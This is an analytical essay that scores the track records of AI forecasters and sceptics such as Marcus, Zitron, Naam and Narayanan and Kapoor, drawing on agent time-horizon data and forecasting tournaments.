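In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. When the year ended, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, for a critique. For each prediction, Habryka wrote the opposite, asked which of the two better described what had happened, and gave a mark between 0 and 1.

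| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (confident falsehoods) | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |
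| Total | 3.25 |

The opposite of predicting seven to ten GPT-4-level models is predicting fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka estimated ability roughly from the amount of computation used in training, and counted more than 20 such models from over ten companies. The opposite therefore fits better, though he gave the prediction partial credit because it pointed at something real. Marcus objected that very few such models existed when he wrote, and that people were surprised to hear him say they would become widespread. His complaint is reasonable because inversion does not distinguish a forecaster who guessed too low a number from one who said that nobody would catch up with OpenAI, though the second would have been much further from the truth.

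The verdict on Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance" depends on whether it is judged by the yardstick he gave in brackets, GPT-5. Habryka marked the prediction plainly false because 2024 brought the first reasoning models, which he considered the biggest advance in years. Marcus answered that he had named GPT-5 explicitly, that OpenAI did not release it that year, and that practically everyone else had thought it imminent. The betting record largely supports him. In January 2024 one prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before 2025. Anyone who copied that forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.58 and a log score of −1.4, worse than a coin flip. Marcus was more accurate than the market about GPT-5's release but wrong about the pace of progress, which was what most of his readers wanted to know.

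Habryka's method has a weakness, because whoever inverts a prediction chooses how to word the opposite. For "modest lasting corporate adoption", Habryka's opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest for any technology in American history. That leaves out adoption that is more than modest but not among the fastest. He and Marcus also disagreed about what counts as adoption. Habryka pointed to companies everywhere trying to put AI into their products, while Marcus said that many had tried it without getting the returns they expected, and that a trial isn't adoption. Inversion also doesn't measure how hard a prediction was to get right. The prediction about hallucinations earned full marks, although few people had expected the problem to be solved within the year.

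Habryka conceded that a score of four out of seven would be defensible and that five would be a serious stretch. Giving Marcus full credit for GPT-5 would bring the total to 4.25. Marcus was grading his own predictions, and most of the gap between 4.25 and seven comes from ones loose enough for two informed people to read differently.

For 2025, Marcus made his predictions easier to check. He published 25, sorted by confidence, and said that Metaculus was setting up a page for them. He was right that nobody would build artificial general intelligence that year, contrary to Musk's forecast, and that AI would replace few if any radiologists. In about half of the 25, however, he predicted that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits, thin profits or patchy regulation. These are forecasts of no change, though they were worth making when famous executives were promising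 the opposite. In one of his riskier predictions, he said with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's rose.

Marcus volunteers some of his wrong predictions. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI could raise another large round of funding, let alone one that valued it at over $150 billion. He had also expected AI-generated misinformation to do more harm than he had seen by then. But he had warned in December 2022 that people would die in connection with chatbots, and he counts a death in 2023 as the first confirmation.

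### Scoring 2,218 claims by machine

Seven predictions are too few to settle much. In 2026 David Goldblatt tried to score every checkable claim Marcus had made in his Substack newsletter since May 2022. That came to 2,218 claims from 474 posts, judged against the evidence available on 2 March 2026. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt concludes that Marcus does better on checkable claims than his critics suggest, and does best when he is specific and technical.

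Goldblatt ran the posts through two AI systems. Claude scored the claims using its own judgement, and the published totals come from that run. As a more conservative cross-check, ChatGPT sorted the material into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documentation. Goldblatt then reconciled the two sets of results. In the discussion on frontpage, he said the systems disagreed on borderline cases but agreed on the clearest groups, including Marcus's warnings about security weaknesses and predictions of a bubble.

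The warnings about security held up, but the predictions that the AI industry was about to collapse did not. One reader remarked that Marcus was best known for those predictions. Others replied that a crash might still come. They may be right, but anyone who acted on the forecast in 2023 would have missed several years of growth.

No human checked the verdicts. Goldblatt acknowledges that it is circular to have a language model judge claims about language models, and says he has no clean answer except that the data are public and anyone can look for mistakes. One reader objected to being asked to do work that Goldblatt hadn't done. Another had built a game in which a language model judged debates between two players, but dropped it after finding the verdicts about as meaningful as random ones. The Claude run also has no table of evidence, so readers cannot trace its verdicts to sources.

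Repetition is probably a bigger problem than the judge. The claims average nearly five per post over almost four years, and Marcus returns to the same themes. If he says 50 times that language models hallucinate, and is right each time, he has made one good observation, but a simple count gives him 50 successes. A commenter proposed linking claims into chains, so that a true statement would earn less credit when Marcus had used it to support a false conclusion. For example, it is true that models still make mistakes, but it does not follow that the industry will collapse. Linking claims like this would be a fairer way to score almost any commentator.

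Marcus's accuracy appears to have risen over the years, and readers disagreed about why. His defenders thought events were increasingly proving him right. One critic thought he had learned to make checkable claims only where nearly everyone agreed, while keeping his grander claims too vague to be proved wrong. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it records whether a claim was true, but not how many people doubted it at the time.

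### Ed Zitron and the dying companies

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and podcaster who also runs a public relations firm, makes a broader case than Marcus does, and much more of it is about money. Luu audited Zitron in 2026 because he was the AI sceptic Luu saw cited most often. In Luu's experience, people cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers.

In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". He said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow either, and that they were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. Luu compared these claims with the companies' results, converted to calendar years.

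| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2023 | Operating profit, 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026, revenue / profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | $47 billion | $83 billion | 30% / 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | $84 billion | $129 billion | 23% / 30% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | $101 billion | $143 billion | 18% / 19% |

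None of the three companies is dying. Meta's profit rose by more than three quarters in two years. In early 2026, though, its profit grew much more slowly than its revenue, which suggests rising costs. Companies also deduct the price of a new data centre from operating profit over several years, so these figures can't show whether spending on AI will eventually pay for itself. But Zitron was wrong to say that the companies had run out of ways to grow.

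Luu criticises Zitron's reasoning more harshly than the result. Zitron argued that Meta was dying because the tracking firm Similarweb estimated that Facebook's monthly users had fallen. Luu says that such estimates give only a rough idea of scale, that most others showed Facebook growing, and that Meta's own figures showed rising use of its products. On Google, Zitron said an executive had damaged the search engine by putting business targets ahead of quality. Luu, who once worked at Google, agrees that search has serious problems. But a company that sacrifices quality for advertising money makes more money, at least for some years, which is the opposite of what Zitron needed to show. Google also has YouTube and a cloud computing business, which could grow even if search did not.

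Luu found arithmetic errors too. Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that something was wrong with the company's accounts. The journalist Timothy B. Lee went through the spreadsheet and found that it left out ten days in February, counted ten days in March twice, and treated two autumn months as one. Once Lee corrected the dates, the discrepancy disappeared.

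When Google forecast 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025, Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over it. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu notes that Zitron's claim also contradicts his argument that Google is desperate enough to push AI into everything, since such a company could easily have inflated its user numbers. Zitron never attached probabilities to his claims. But if "someone should have been fired" means 99% certainty, that one miss has a log score of −4.6, and he would need well over 400 correct predictions at the same confidence to bring his average back to −0.02.

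Luu tries to be fair about what counts as a miss. A Reddit user had listed a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years among Zitron's failures. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction didn't fail, but it was close to a tautology for a company expected to lose money, and Luu left it out. He also left out claims too vague to judge, which became more common after Zitron wrote that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful.

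Luu acknowledges limits to the audit. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions and read the posts behind it, so another list might have given a somewhat different record. He expects that errors remain, and he corrected one after publication when a reader pointed out that he had probably misread which OpenAI model Zitron meant. Luu had applied the same standard to futurists in 2022, and he thought Zitron's reasoning was about as good as theirs. He found the closest match in Kurzweil, who kept predicting dramatic progress and moving the date, as Zitron does with the end of progress.

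One bad forecasting record doesn't discredit the sceptics' whole view. Luu himself has written that METR's time-horizon series isn't meaningful and that many widely cited AI tests are flawed, and those criticisms are central to the sceptics' case. Better evidence for that case appeared in November 2026.

### How long a job AI can finish at work

Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist known for predicting early how cheap solar power and batteries would become. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued against the idea that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Two months later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the length of the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the length that forecasters infer from tests.

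To represent the forecasters' side, Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. At 80% success, the converted figure was 33 times the horizon found inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The pace in the original *AI 2027* scenario gave ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Researchers at these companies can therefore expect an agent to finish a job alone four times out of five only if the job would take a person no more than roughly ten minutes.

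The AI Futures Project gave its own scenario 70–90% for pace. Naam's assessment seems to conflict with that score, but they can both be right because the project graded itself largely on test results, revenue and computing power, while Naam looked at ordinary work.

OpenAI's own numbers support him on the main point. They come from its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long a person would have needed. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve on which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The last two columns below come from fitting such a curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month.

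| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2¼ hours | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, especially the 80% ones, which lie far outside the range of the data. Still, October's figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a pace not far from the one METR finds on its tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed. OpenAI's agents got much better at sometimes finishing long jobs, but they hardly improved at finishing short ones reliably. That fits the sceptics' complaint about reliability and Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters would have predicted.

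A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI at work would be 20 months behind AI on tests. This would be a delay rather than a refutation if reliability at work started to improve as quickly as test results have, but so far it hasn't.

Both halves of the comparison are uncertain. On the test side, METR's older set of tasks is almost too easy to measure the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions. It also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if all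 of that error favoured the forecasters, Naam's 33 would fall only to about 14.

In an earlier report in the same series, published in September, OpenAI explained that an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and that the analysis left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warned in November that those choices may have changed since March. If people give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement.

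Naam also answers critics who raise the problem of impossible tasks, which make an 80% success threshold harder to reach. Suppose that 15% of requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions were muddled or the experiment could never have worked. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length, so its measured horizon is zero however capable it is. METR's tests have less of this problem because people had already completed most of the tasks. Some of the 33-fold gap therefore reflects the messiness of work rather than weakness in the machines. But that messiness still matters to an employer who wants to hand over a whole job.

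An average also hides how uneven the agents are. OpenAI estimated that they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers a finished model to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are still central to AI development. METR found a similar split when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests that month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do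 best where a computer can check the answer, because that is where companies can most easily train them by trial and error.

The agents are still useful to the people who have them. In September OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Naam's comparison counts only work that agents do alone, so it leaves out a day's work that an agent completes with two corrections. EconoTimes reports that, in a hypothetical survey, OpenAI's median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents. Those researchers work for a company that sells such agents, but that is still a lot to give up for a tool that can be relied on alone for only about ten minutes.

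The largest gap in Naam's evidence is Anthropic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, only automation of some parts. METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence and hasn't published task-by-task results like OpenAI's. Without such results, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents are far more reliable than its competitors' or speed up research while failing just as often.

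## The case that a good record on capabilities does not settle how fast the world will change

Moderate sceptics accept most of what fast-progress forecasters say about capabilities, including that AI is improving quickly and that results have often beaten expectations. But they don't think that predicting test scores well makes someone a reliable guide to how soon, or how completely, AI will transform the economy. One reason is the gap Naam describes between tests and office work. They would still have doubts if that gap closed, because most of the obstacles they have in mind lie outside the software.

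### Right about direction, unproven on speed

The philosopher Dan Williams published his version of this position, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", on 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann announcement. He contrasts it with what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which consists of three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this feedback loop (recursive self-improvement) will make progress much faster. The second is that the loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The third is that the world will change very soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in ten years.

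He first rejects several bad reasons for doubting this. One is that today's models are just fancy autocomplete or "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Another is that AI can't do things it already does or is plainly on course to do. He also rejects confident predictions that deep learning is about to hit a wall, and the assumption that human abilities rest on some mysterious mechanism that no machine could copy.

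He then grants that the people he affectionately calls crazy are right about the direction. AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the superintelligence perspective seriously, and he thinks even company leaders are worth listening to. He contrasts these leaders with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood-testing technology that didn't work, whereas AI verifiably does. Capability trends and the forecasts of the past few years also support the direction. But each of the three claims also involves a speed and a scale, and he doubts those parts.

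His first reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Before looking at any details, a reader should think it very unlikely that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen in the next few years. Suppose she puts the probability at 1%. Evidence that is 20 times as likely in a world about to be transformed as in one changing gradually should raise her estimate to about 17%. Evidence that is only twice as likely should raise it to about 2%.

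The numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about that ratio. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would shock people who expected AI to stall much more than people who expected it to master mathematics, where a computer can check every step, but still take decades to change hospitals and factories.

Williams is sceptical of the superintelligence perspective but knows of no decisive argument against it. He therefore thinks responsible sceptics must accept that it may be true, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Even if the arguments for doubt succeed, they show only that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual. A reader who accepted them all would still have to prepare for the same kind of change, but would have more time.

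### The steps between a score and its effects

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a long causal chain between better AI and social change. Researchers improve a model, companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and organisations or laws change so that people can make full use of them. Any of these steps can take years.

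Radiology is their favourite example. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, yet it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his 2016 forecast, according to the magazine Prospect. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and that the reason doesn't seem to be any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. If so, Hinton could have been right about the software to within a few years and still have given terrible career advice.

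A forecaster can predict test scores correctly and still misjudge how fast the world will change. Suppose she is 90% sure that a model will reach some score, and gives each of three later steps needed for a social change a 70% chance of following within five years. If the steps are independent, the chance of the social change is about 31%. Forecasters who expect rapid adoption reject the assumption of independence. They think highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If a single advance had a 70% chance of achieving all three steps, the overall chance would be 63%.

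Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree in this way. At the time of the exchange Epoch AI describes, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI explains that a crucial difference is how much each thinks benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. A jump on a programming benchmark should therefore shorten Lifland's timeline more than Erdil's, even if both had expected it.

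This also makes it less surprising that, in the AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey, which Epoch AI helped analyse, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the next year's results about as well as those who expected it later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, said that models were becoming more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict.

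Revenue does not fit that summary well. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers were paying this much for useful AI, or at least for the hope of it, much sooner than a fairly bullish group of forecasters had expected. Moderates can reply that spending on a technology is an early step towards its wider effects, and that companies spent heavily on electric motors long before they gained much from them.

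Narayanan and Kapoor see Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as further support. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects were, overall, not even in the right direction. They add that he conceded this in a podcast discussion. Their criticism is fair on propaganda and the splintering of the internet, but too harsh on the economy, because he was right about revenue and investment.

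Economists' forecasts diverge for similar reasons. According to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a model that includes only what current AI could automate predicts that AI will add less than one percentage point to economic growth over the next decade, while models in which AI makes further discoveries easier predict far higher growth. Benchmarks cannot show which model is right. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, not about the machines.

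### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. It forecasts that AI will be important, but that its economic and social effects will unfold over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. The paper draws on the electrification of American factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

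They described this as their median outcome but gave no probabilities, so a Brier score cannot be calculated. Some of the claims can still be compared with later evidence.

**Slow adoption.** The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Todd's figure for the end of 2025, 5.7% of work tasks, suggests that use has grown since, though tasks and hours are different measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds mixed evidence. People have taken up AI at record speed, but no effect has appeared in the economy as a whole. That could mean that adoption is slow, or that AI is in the flat early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates while firms reorganise, then climbs.

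Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly in high-stakes work. They had reason to expect this, because a sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical software company Epic had looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing depended partly on the doctor's own decision. Later estimates of how much doctors use AI vary with what counts as use. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Doctors plainly consult AI a great deal, but neither figure shows them handing decisions over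 to it, which is what the prediction was mainly about.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the future depends on chance that good human forecasters are already near the limit. The ForecastBench result fits this so far, since most entrants are AI systems and none had reliably beaten the market price. But beating a market is a different test from beating a trained team, and Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their prediction needed sharpening. For instance, they hadn't decided whether an AI should get credit for being better calibrated.

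**Persuasion.** They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. This is very hard to test, because in a proper experiment researchers would have to talk people into harming themselves. In existing studies, researchers have asked volunteers for small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. The AI Digest's survey included a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category and the question never resolved.

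Their record looks worst on AI research. Later in 2025 they wrote in their newsletter that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That was too strong. METR thinks the recent speed-up at Anthropic is probably due mostly to AI, though the speed-up is some way from a runaway loop. Their milder claim, that automation of AI research would increase gradually rather than suddenly, has held up. But it doesn't count for much against their opponents, because the AI Futures Project also expects continuous, though very steep, growth.

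### The missing quadrant

In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, to found STABL, a non-profit that will study what slows or speeds up AI's effects. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sorts opinion on a two-axis chart by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles.

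Many AI executives take AI's capabilities seriously but give little weight to the obstacles to using them. They expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, which is why they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think few people take both the capabilities and the obstacles seriously, and they count themselves among those few. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to determine how quickly AI has its effects.

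Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, and what prevents researchers from doing more testing by computer simulation. If institutions can speed up, the pace of change is partly a political choice, and a forecaster who knows only about AI will predict it badly.

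Their other main claim is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. To test open-ended performance, they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is good evidence of a gap in 2026. To show that the gap is growing, they will need to repeat the test at several dates, and they plan to do so with newer models. OpenAI's and METR's recent findings also show agents doing worse when answers are hard to check, but they don't establish that open-ended performance has not improved.

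### The barriers that fell

In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write down suitable rules. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* uses this as a warning about claimed barriers to progress, because deep learning removed this one within a decade. Today's models do many things that nobody could write rules for. Frey and Osborne also thought that computers would do best where success was quantifiable and easy to evaluate. This second barrier looks rather like the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, so it has lasted better than the first.

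Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only expand testing on real roads cautiously. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data the machines needed, and future AI may need far less. It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users when the boldest will set the pace. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using AI, so they could reach superintelligence while hospitals were still deciding which AI systems to buy.

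Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need to learn from experience in the real world. Earlier breakthroughs don't settle this disagreement, because deep learning removed a limit on what software could do. There is very little evidence yet either way on whether software can also remove limits set by courts, voters and clinical trials.

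Some moderates have changed their minds anyway. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that models' inability to learn as people do made them less productive at work. He still thinks so, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

A more serious accusation is that moderates can keep shifting their position indefinitely. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* remarks that "slow" timelines are shorter than they were before ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis strikes many readers as almost tautological, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. They were at least consistent, because they also told readers not to move towards their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. But if no news about capabilities counts for or against their thesis, only evidence about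 AI's effects can test it, and the AI Futures Project complains that it could never get them to say when they expect those effects.

### Predictions with dates

They have since offered some. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. The table adds one prediction about 2027 from the newsletter.

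| What Narayanan and Kapoor expect | By when | Position of the *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| A world much like that of 2025 | 2027 | Probably agree |
| AI may beat the best humans on every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports | 2027 or 2028 | Agree |
| Probably no strong AGI; people still do most jobs; AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Agree, "though only barely" |
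| AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Agree |
| No strong AGI in use; otherwise the normal-technology view has failed | 2035 | Disagree: medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Humans still outperform the best AI in many jobs | About 2075 | Disagree |

Two of the six are only claims that something may happen, so they can hardly turn out false. The larger difficulty is that the two sides expect almost the same things this decade. The statement came out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. If the world in early 2029 looks much as it did in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right, but their record will be little better than that of Kokotajlo, who said the same.

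All five authors expected AI to remain unable to discover new science for more than two years beyond September 2026, but it was already doing so by then if mathematics counts as science. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may not count as independent, but Williams credits AI systems themselves with the earlier Millennium Prize proof. The prediction could still hold if "science" means experiments on the physical world.

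The 2035 test is the most valuable because Narayanan and Kapoor named in advance the event that would prove them wrong. It may still be hard to apply, since they have also argued that people won't necessarily know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it. A forecast of the share of working hours in which people use AI, with a stated year and probability, would be much easier to score. They already use that measure to argue that adoption is slow.

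## What forecasting tournaments and surveys recorded

Since 2022, several research groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts about AI and published both the accurate and the inaccurate ones. The organisers wrote the questions, so participants could not select only their lucky predictions afterwards. If one kind of forecaster was more accurate, these results should show it.

The participants in these tournaments and surveys don't correspond exactly to the sceptics and enthusiasts in the public argument. Organisers recruited people for their forecasting record, their expertise or their interest in AI, and did not group them by whether they were sceptics or enthusiasts. But superforecasters have usually expected less from AI than domain experts have, and the people who answered one survey about 2025 expected a great deal from it.

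### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast and debate threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The institute hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the next few years well hold any particular view of the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

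Four of them were about AI benchmarks. The table shows how much probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
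| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, though they too gave each result less than an even chance. The results were far from independent, because the same advances in language models raised the scores on all of them. It is safer to treat them as one large surprise, to which the experts gave two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions had been independent, the ratio for the whole set of results would have been about 65.

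Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps people who know a technology well tend to expect more of it, which helped the experts on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. There are too few questions to tell whether the experts did better on AI because of this tendency or because they understood AI better.

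Individual participants were less accurate than the mechanical baselines, but the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation. A comparison sample of educated members of the public would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament for accuracy.

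The organisers then sorted participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Participants who feared that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 were about as accurate on the 38 short-run questions as those who thought the idea absurd. This is a weak test, since most of the 38 had nothing to do with AI. The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

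### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, working with the AI Futures Project, asked people to forecast how far AI would advance by the end of the year. The 421 respondents came mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Of the groups in these studies, this one came closest to a team of fast-progress forecasters. Half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

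| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
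| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents predicted most of the benchmark scores well. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where models beat the median forecast by 20 points. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to rise much more than it did.

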